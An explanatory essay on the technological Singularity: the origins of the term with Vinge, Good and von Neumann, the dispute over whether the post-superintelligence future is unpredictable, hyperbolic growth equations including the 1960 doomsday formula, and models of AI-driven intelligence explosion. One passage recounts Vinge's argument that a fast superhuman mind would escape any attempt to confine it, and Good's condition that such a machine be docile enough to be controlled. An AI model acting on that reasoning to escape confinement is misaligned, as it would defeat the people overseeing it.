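# The technological Singularity and the claim that nothing can be predicted beyond superintelligence

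## What the Singularity means and where the word came from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human, and human affairs change beyond recognition. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named it in the early 1980s. He expected the new minds to take over inventing, and he concluded that people living before the Singularity could not know what would follow. People now often express that conclusion by saying that "all bets are off" once superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence here means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task.

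Other writers use the word differently. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings from the literature. They range from accelerating technological change to the moment when acceleration ends and growth begins to slow, which is close to the opposite. A reader can accept some of these and reject others, so it matters which one a speaker has in mind when saying that nobody can predict what happens after the Singularity.

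### The metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses the regular behaviour it has elsewhere. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero from above and has no value at zero itself. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value of x, which is x with any minus sign removed, is zero at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there. The slope is −1 to the left of the corner and +1 to the right, and the function has no slope at the corner itself. Extending the left-hand line past zero would give the wrong value for every positive x.

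The Long Now Foundation traces the metaphor to the theory of black holes, which contains the infinite kind of singularity. When a large enough star collapses, its gravity grows so strong that escaping would require moving faster than light. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape, so no light from inside reaches people outside. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that the star's mass ends up at a point of zero volume and infinite density. At such a point, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, an equation "ceases to give physically useful or meaningful results". Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that general relativity no longer applies there and that another theory must replace it.

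Writers on the future often confuse a black hole's horizon, which hides things from people outside, with its singularity, where a theory breaks down.

Vinge used the word "singularity" mainly to suggest a breakdown. In 1998 he replied to critics that he meant "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He denied that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. In the slides for a later lecture, Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he drew the analogy from both mathematics, where a singularity involves the loss of some regularity, and physics, where it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

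Popular accounts tend to pick the part he rejected. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for instance, derives the name from a function that goes to infinity, and identifies the function as the rate of progress. Sandberg regrets this reading because it lets people dismiss the subject as unphysical, and he found few writers, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible. He prefers the view of the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that singularities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

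On Vinge's reading, the metaphor implies only that our present model will fail, which is a fairly modest claim. A better model may or may not exist. At the corner in the absolute-value graph, for example, a single straight line fails, but a rule with two cases works. Showing that no model will work would take an argument beyond the metaphor.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The first use of "singularity" for technological progress that Vinge knew of goes back to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and changes in the way people live, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity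 in the history of the race", past which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, sometimes printing it as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation he does not date. In a letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Ulam (1957) described the draft article as "written in haste" to meet a deadline. The sentence does not mention thinking machines or claim that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. A person can be sure that a way of life is ending and still have a fair idea of what will replace it.

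"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the study of functions of complex numbers, where it means a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. In any neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function takes every complex value, with at most one exception. Both men knew the term, but Ulam may have used "essential" only to mean "fundamental". Ulam called most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War and about the fighting itself "amazingly correct". But he also reported that almost as soon as the war ended, von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely, and it did not come.

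An older use of the language of singularity centred on failed prediction. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood points to an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell wrote of "singular points", where an influence too small for anyone to take into account decides a large outcome, as when a spark sets a forest on fire. He observed that someone balanced on a ridge between two valleys cannot predict which one a tiny deviation will lead into. Prediction fails only partly in this case, because the person can see both valleys.

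The link to machine intelligence came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1959) set out the central idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research lecture for IBM. He reasoned that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

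The most widely quoted version appeared six years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Whether repeated improvement would cause an explosion depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find, which the definition does not specify.

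Good thought fewer things were unpredictable than Vinge did. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought a theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He was unsure how the machines it went on to design would be engineered, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he did not conclude that nothing could be conjectured about the world containing them.

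Vinge combined von Neumann's word, "singularity", with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. According to a 2001 interview excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s entry for "Singularity", he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, an American magazine of popular science and science fiction. The dictionary's editors have found no earlier use of the word in this sense. Vinge wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, the world "will pass far beyond our understanding". He called this transition "a kind of singularity" and compared it with the tangled space-time deep inside a black hole. He thought it made little difference whether humans used silicon or DNA to create these intelligences.

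The column's evidence came from his own trade, science fiction. He believed the singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. A story set more than a century ahead, he argued, needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. This shows how hard it is to write a convincing novel, which needs far more detail than a forecast does about how people live, talk and earn money.

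In the 2001 interview, Vinge also explained how he differed from von Neumann. He thought they both expected progress to make the future unknowable, but he saw the fundamental cause as technology creating something smarter than a human. Ulam's sentence contains no claim about unknowability, however, so Vinge seems to have credited von Neumann with an idea that was his own.

### The essay of 1993

Vinge set out the idea at length in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four routes by which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

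- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware made Vinge confident that the event was near. He thought that using computers to extend human minds, which he called intelligence amplification, was a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems are already solved in the human brain.

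Vinge argued for the size of the change by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The comparison is a reason to expect a large break, but it is little help in judging how much anyone could work out beforehand. Vinge acknowledged this when he wrote about what would happen a month or two after the event: "I have only analogies to point to".

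Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that nobody could keep one locked up. He compared such a mind to a person confined at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would find a way out. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of mind, which is human in character but much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be better in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for what the dog would experience as a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

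The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters for prediction. A weakly superhuman mind would have human motives and make human kinds of mistakes, only sooner, so much of what people know about one another would apply to it. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence tacitly assume this easier case. He admitted that it is difficult to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. Even so, he recommended thinking about strong superhumanity as the way to reach "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world", which suggests that he thought some guesses could be better than others.

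The essay makes many such guesses. Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work as the Singularity approached, and competition between states and companies to defeat any attempt at a ban. He wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility afterwards, and that there would still be plenty of niches for automation of roughly human ability. Sandberg observes that even this founding text uses the word "Singularity" in several senses, which helps explain why readers understood it differently. Two years later, in the Wired interview *Singular Visionary* (1995), Vinge said without qualification that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

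The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his 2005 best-seller *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses it for a future period in which technology advances so fast, and with such far-reaching effects, that it permanently changes human life. He believes exponential trends show roughly when that period will begin.

### Pulling the claims apart

By the late 1990s people had been discussing the Singularity for years but had rarely defined it precisely. Robin Hanson, an American economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought these conversations were too unfocused to examine the idea properly, so he organised an online debate. Hanson (1998) records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good, the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge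 replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join then debated the idea on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Vinge noted that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. This group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

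One of the commentators was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints his contribution with seven others. Bostrom separated three claims that people meant by the word. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superhuman machines appeared, but people had foreseen much of what followed, it would be unclear whether no Singularity had occurred or whether one had occurred and Vinge had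 been wrong about its nature.

Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling. He had a deeper objection to including Unpredictability in the definition, which was that it makes the very strong claim that we cannot know what the world will be like after the Singularity, not just that we don't know now. In an earlier mailing-list exchange, Bostrom (1997) had also noticed that if the Singularity is defined by the failure of prediction, whether it occurs depends on who is predicting. If one observer finds a way to make some meaningful forecast, the Singularity does not occur for that observer, even though computing power explodes as it does for everyone else. A prediction horizon, the date beyond which someone can no longer forecast usefully, therefore depends on the forecaster's knowledge as well as on events.

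Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who had also taken part in 1998, later sorted the same material into three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart |
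| Event Horizon | Minds that surpass human intelligence will make the future different in kind from the past. | Knowing what such a mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent to superintelligence is rapid. | Good, Yudkowsky |

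The core claims are broadly compatible. If change is accelerating, superhuman minds may come sooner than people expect. If those minds can improve themselves, their self-improvement becomes a new source of acceleration, and the world they shape may well differ in kind from the present one.

The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what computers will do in 2099. According to the strong Event Horizon claim, the forecaster cannot succeed, because humans cannot predict what a smarter mind will do. The forecast is also wrong under the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because human engineers thinking at the speed of neurons produced the curve, and progress would be much faster once the designers were machines thinking at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky describes both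 of these conflicts. The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict with each other. To say that self-improvement will accelerate until it reaches physical limits is to make a definite prediction about the world after smarter-than-human minds, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out.

Nobody can therefore consistently hold the popular combination of these views, in which exponential curves give the date, machines then improve themselves explosively, and nothing can be said about the result. Evidence for one of the strong claims also counts against the other two. A long run of accurate forecasts from smooth curves, continuing after machines had surpassed people, would support Kurzweil's school and count against Vinge's.

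The Event Horizon school is the one that bears on whether anything can be predicted beyond superintelligence, and Vinge stated its thesis in a stronger and a weaker form. In the 1998 debate he reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the email list, added that these points leave the form of the post-human world entirely open, and that he enjoyed speculating about it. "Less understandable" is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable", and by then he was defending the weaker version as "still very credible".

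The mild unpredictability claim is that progress driven by superintelligence would be harder to understand in advance than past progress has been. This still allows for a good deal of knowledge about the future. In an example from Wood, published by Transpolitica, a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay. Nobody can say when the bomb will explode, but the explosion will clearly be devastating.

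The strong unpredictability claim, often phrased as "all bets are off," is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence. Because this claim is universal, one well-founded and useful forecast about that world would refute it. The mild claim could still be true even if there were many such forecasts.

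## Growth equations that run to infinity

One argument for the strong unpredictability claim is mathematical. Some growth equations give an infinite value on a definite date and no meaningful value after it, so it can seem that we can't know anything about the future beyond that date either. Vinge denied that anything becomes infinite, but others have fitted such equations to the history of world population and the world economy. One of the resulting dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed.

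### How a curve can have a date with infinity

Suppose that x is the size of something that grows, such as a population, and that it follows this equation:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here dx/dt is the amount x gains per unit of time, and a and b are fixed numbers. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b, which is the gain as a fraction of the current size. The exponent b therefore controls how strongly size affects the growth rate.

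If b is 0, the growth rate is a at every size. This is exponential growth, and the solution is x = x₀·e^(at), where x₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. With a = 0.1, x doubles every 6.9 units of time. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

If b is above 0, the growth rate rises as x grows. Dividing the equation by x^(1+b) and integrating gives

x = (x₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

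The bracket starts positive and shrinks steadily. As it approaches zero, x rises without limit, reaching infinity at t = 1/(a·b·x₀^b). This is hyperbolic growth. Since a·x₀^b is the growth rate at the start, the time left before x reaches infinity is 1/(b × current growth rate).

With a = 0.1, b = 1 and x₀ = 1, the solution is x = 10/(10 − t). The table compares it with the exponential that starts at the same size and growth rate.

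| Time | Exponential (b = 0) | Hyperbolic (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbolic curve completes its first three doublings at t = 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of them (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on) fits into 10 units of time. With other positive values of b, the doubling times shrink faster or more slowly, but they still add up to a finite total. After the blow-up at t = 10, the formula gives meaningless negative values, such as x = −10 at t = 11.

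At t = 2 the two curves differ by only about 2%, less than the error in most historical data, so someone living through the early part of a hyperbola could easily take it for an exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which adds randomness to equations of this kind, points out that an observer cannot work out from the fixed equation how early the difference would show.

Growing faster than every exponential is also not enough to reach infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dx/dt = x·log(x), where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate rises without limit as x grows, but slowly, and the solution is the starting value raised to the power e^t. Starting from 2, x passes 160 at t = 2, a million at t = 3 and ten thousand trillion at t = 4, but it is finite at every date.

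Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a general test for whether a growing quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. The test adds up the time the quantity takes to gain each small amount, all the way to infinity, and checks whether the total is finite. The equation with x·log(x) gives an infinite total, but raising the logarithm to any power above 1, even 1.01, makes the total finite. No historical record could distinguish a power of 1 from a power of 1.01, so data alone may not settle whether a very fast curve would reach infinity in a finite time.

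### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Researchers who studied animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food until their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against nature, they reasoned, so its growth rate might rise with its size. In the equation above, that means b is greater than 0.

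They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. They used least squares, a method that chooses the numbers in a formula so as to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. It gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to b = 1.01, so this is almost the same kind of curve as the worked example. The estimates deviated from it by about 7%, taking the root mean square. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula, with the evidence available in his day, to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

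The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. As a decimal year it was 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The paper was partly a reply to people who expected famine to stop population growth. It pointed out that technology had kept up with population growth for about a hundred generations, and predicted that it would do so for at least three more. People's great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve, it said, but would be "squeezed to death". The paper also included, for fun, a backward calculation that put the first human being, a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. It explained that the formula assumes people who can communicate, which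 loses its meaning in the remote past.

The table sets the formula's values for the middle of each year beside rounded estimates of the real population, both in billions.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern says in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that it fell behind around 1993. The real and predicted populations were nearly equal at about that time, so a small difference in the population figures is enough to explain the disagreement.

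The growth rate showed much earlier that the formula was failing. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.7% in 1990, 3.8% in 2000 and over 15% in 2020. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, translates this into doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The mathematician Sarah Hart points out that the population took 48 years to go from 2 billion to 4 billion, which it reached in 1974, and another 48 years to reach 8 billion. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, calls this slowing down to "merely exponential growth", which works out at about 1.4% a year. Because the population had started out above the curve, it took decades of slower growth to fall behind, and the formula looked accurate long after its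 mechanism had stopped working.

The mechanism stopped working because people had fewer children. According to Hart, women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Cohen's criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation, in which growth depends only on population size, but the paper's closing pages do discuss smaller families. There, von Foerster and his co-authors called for a control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat", and wrote that holding the population steady would mean halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by almost exactly that much.

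A refit with modern data shows that the hyperbola fits only a limited period. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found roughly exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, then a slow acceleration, then a sudden shift around 1700 to a steeper curve that would reach infinity in 2030. He attributes the shift to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The steeper curve fits the data well from 1700 to 2000, but the actual population has been below it since.

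Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, replaces the infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This forecast already looks doubtful. DeGeurin reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the world had about 8.3 billion people in October 2026. However, that figure comes from the United Nations, whose totals run slightly higher than the World Bank series Yakovenko used. Hart cites estimates that the population will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

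### Whether the date was a forecast

As the date approached, *Science* published Javier Birchenall's retrospective, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, who had known von Foerster and discussed the doomsday paper with him, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's modelling innovation, its successes and its eventual failure, but thinks he missed the joke. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. According to Rocha, he did not believe that doomsday would come in 2026, and he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. Rocha says von Foerster's larger point was that extrapolating from past data fails when a system can adapt.

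The paper's subtitle supports Rocha, since it says only that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. The authors also drew the distinction themselves in the title of a 1962 follow-up, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which is listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. But they also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and not everybody recognized the joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race".

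Rocha is probably right that nobody meant the infinity literally. But the equation also gave finite values for every year before 2026, and researchers kept checking them. Umpleby's list includes a 1975 note in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and another from 1987 that reported the population "Still Ahead of Schedule". Those values can be tested however the infinity was meant, and from 2000 onwards they were badly wrong.

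### Economic versions

Economists arrived at the same equation by thinking about ideas. Everyone can use a new way of growing wheat at once, whereas a loaf eaten by one person is gone. More people produce more inventions, and everybody can benefit from each one. Michael Kremer built this into a model of population in 1993. He assumed that for most of history, population rose until it had absorbed any gain in living standards, and so kept pace with technology. If technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people, the population's growth rate is too, which is the case b = 1.

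Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer estimated b at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, on data that stopped in 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide. Roodman also describes the earlier model by Ronald Lee that Kremer adapted. Lee's model contains much the same economic forces, but its solutions grow as double exponentials, like Ord's example, and never reach infinity. Kremer reintroduced the infinity by changing the mathematical form of the relationships.

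Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included chance in his model. He treated history as one of many possible paths, since a plague or a change of climate might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years. In his model the growth rate of world output has a part that rises with the size of the economy, a constant part for wear and decay, and a random shock at every instant. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found b = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This agrees with *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), which found that world output up to 1973 followed a hyperbola, rising in inverse proportion to the square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity, which is equivalent to b = 0.5.

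Even with random shocks, Roodman's model makes an explosion almost certain. Starting from output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, and the probability that no explosion ever comes is about 10^−69. That probability is only as reliable as the model, and there is reason to doubt that the model describes the present. By the rule for the time remaining, a curve with b = 0.55 that blows up in 28 years must already be growing by about 6.5% a year. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. The calculation is rough because it ignores the shocks, but it suggests that the real economy was already growing much more slowly than the curve when he made the projection.

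Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible. He concludes only that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth in rich countries make it look. He points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the economist assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Once every input depends on output, growth tends to speed up or collapse. He simulated two such economies whose starting stocks of technology and capital differed by about a third of one percent. Output exploded in one around the year 1800, while the other sank into permanent poverty.

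The same long history also fits a model without a hyperbola. Roodman describes how Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge, represented two million years of output as a sum of exponentials, each faster than the last, for the eras that began with toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson extrapolated to the next era and suggested that output might then double within days. That would transform the world, but output would reach infinity only through an endless series of such eras.

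Economists who study artificial intelligence have mostly asked whether automation could bring back accelerating growth. Population growth no longer rises with output, but the number of machines doing research might. In an influential 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines gradually take over the tasks involved in producing goods and ideas. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the ones that improve slowest hold back the whole economy, however cheap the rest become, and continuing automation can produce only steady exponential growth. If machines take over every task in producing ideas, output in the model can reach infinity in finite time.

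*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, looks for signs of this kind of growth in economic data. Nordhaus argued that if computers and information can easily replace other inputs, capital should take a growing share of national income and productivity growth should speed up. In American data he found some evidence that capital's share was growing but none that productivity growth was speeding up, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data ended before today's AI systems existed, so his result is weak evidence about how they will affect the economy.

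Newer work allows for both possibilities. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which output generates data, data allows more automation, and automation raises output. The proof that this economy explodes starts with a poorer one that gets nothing from human labour. Output reaches infinity even there, so it must do so no later in the full economy. The latest possible date comes from the same expression as in the worked example, with the stock of data in place of x.

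*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which more machines are of little use without more or better workers. Automation alone cannot then sustain long-run growth. Energy supply, the electricity grid, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could also slow growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that a broad range of models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour, but it also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9% to American output over ten years. These forecasts differ because of disagreement about whether machines can replace people in the last few tasks, and growth equations simply assume an answer.

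### What an infinite value implies

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes growth will actually become infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* describes a recent model in which AI systems speed up research on AI software, and reports that the researchers who built it also treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Most physicists treat the infinity inside a black hole the same way. A growth equation that runs to infinity must stop being accurate before the date on which it gives an infinite value.

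A growth equation that runs to infinity doesn't show what will replace it, or whether to expect a plateau, a vast expansion or a collapse. Ord compares hyperbolic growth with an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. The S-curve's equation has a second term, for something like overcrowding, which is too small to notice while the population is small but takes over later. Hyperbolic growth could level off in the same way, perhaps soon and perhaps only after the quantity has grown a millionfold. Roodman adds that growth could destroy something it depends on, such as natural resources, and go into reverse.

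However, someone can choose among them using data the equation leaves out. Birth rates fell for about thirty years before world population dropped below the doomsday curve, so an observer who counted births could have anticipated the break while the curve still fitted. The old formula has no meaningful value for any date after mid-November 2026, but demographers have a fairly precise forecast for the late twenty-first century because they count births and deaths instead of extending a curve.

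## Machines that design better machines

A company that owns a program able to do research can make as many copies as its computers can run, so AI could restart the accelerating growth that ended when birth rates fell. In Good's intelligence explosion, the programs also design better programs, but how fast they would improve doesn't follow from his argument.

People in the field call the passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence a takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft takeoff lasts years to decades. During the 1998 debate, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. His second most likely outcome was that people never learn to manage complex software, so no Singularity occurs. He told his critics that a soft takeoff "would be ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

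### The loop, step by step

Vinge's comparison with evolution also led him to expect rapid progress, since minds that run "what if" simulations faster than people do should reach each invention sooner. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates how much faster machines might be by counting steps that must happen in sequence. A human neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor performed about a hundred times that many operations in a day. Yudkowsky admits that an operation is much simpler than a remark. But inventions build on one another, so thinking twice as fast might produce a chain of them in half the time, which hiring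 twice as many engineers does not do.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. AI systems that take over research tasks enlarge a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

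Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run 20 million automated researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The number could be about ten times higher or lower. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. They assume that systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's systems do.

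### Whether each round is faster than the last

A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Economists describe the balance between workforce growth and rising difficulty with a number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total research effort spent so far doubles. Software quality here means the amount of research labour that a fixed set of computers can supply, so if AI does all the research, doubling the quality doubles the workforce.

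To double quality once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous doubling, and a workforce twice as large supplies it. The time needed, as a multiple of the time for the previous doubling, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort and, even with the doubled workforce, about 1.35 times as long. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first takes a year.

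| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |

When r is above 1, this is hyperbolic growth with b = 1 − 1/r. If r stayed at 2, the formula would reach infinity after 3.4 years. Software cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) allow for this by lowering r a little at every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling.

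### Easy improvements come first

In 1998 Hanson in effect gave reasons to think that r is low. He described an imaginary engineer that keeps making itself 1% smarter and finds the task equally hard each time. Its intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. He argued that real engineers make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the benefit of more schooling eventually falls off, because teachers teach the most valuable ideas early. Average IQ scores rose for most of a century without accelerating. Computers had also made engineers far more capable for decades, but the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, known as Moore's law, had not sped up, because the design problems had become harder too.

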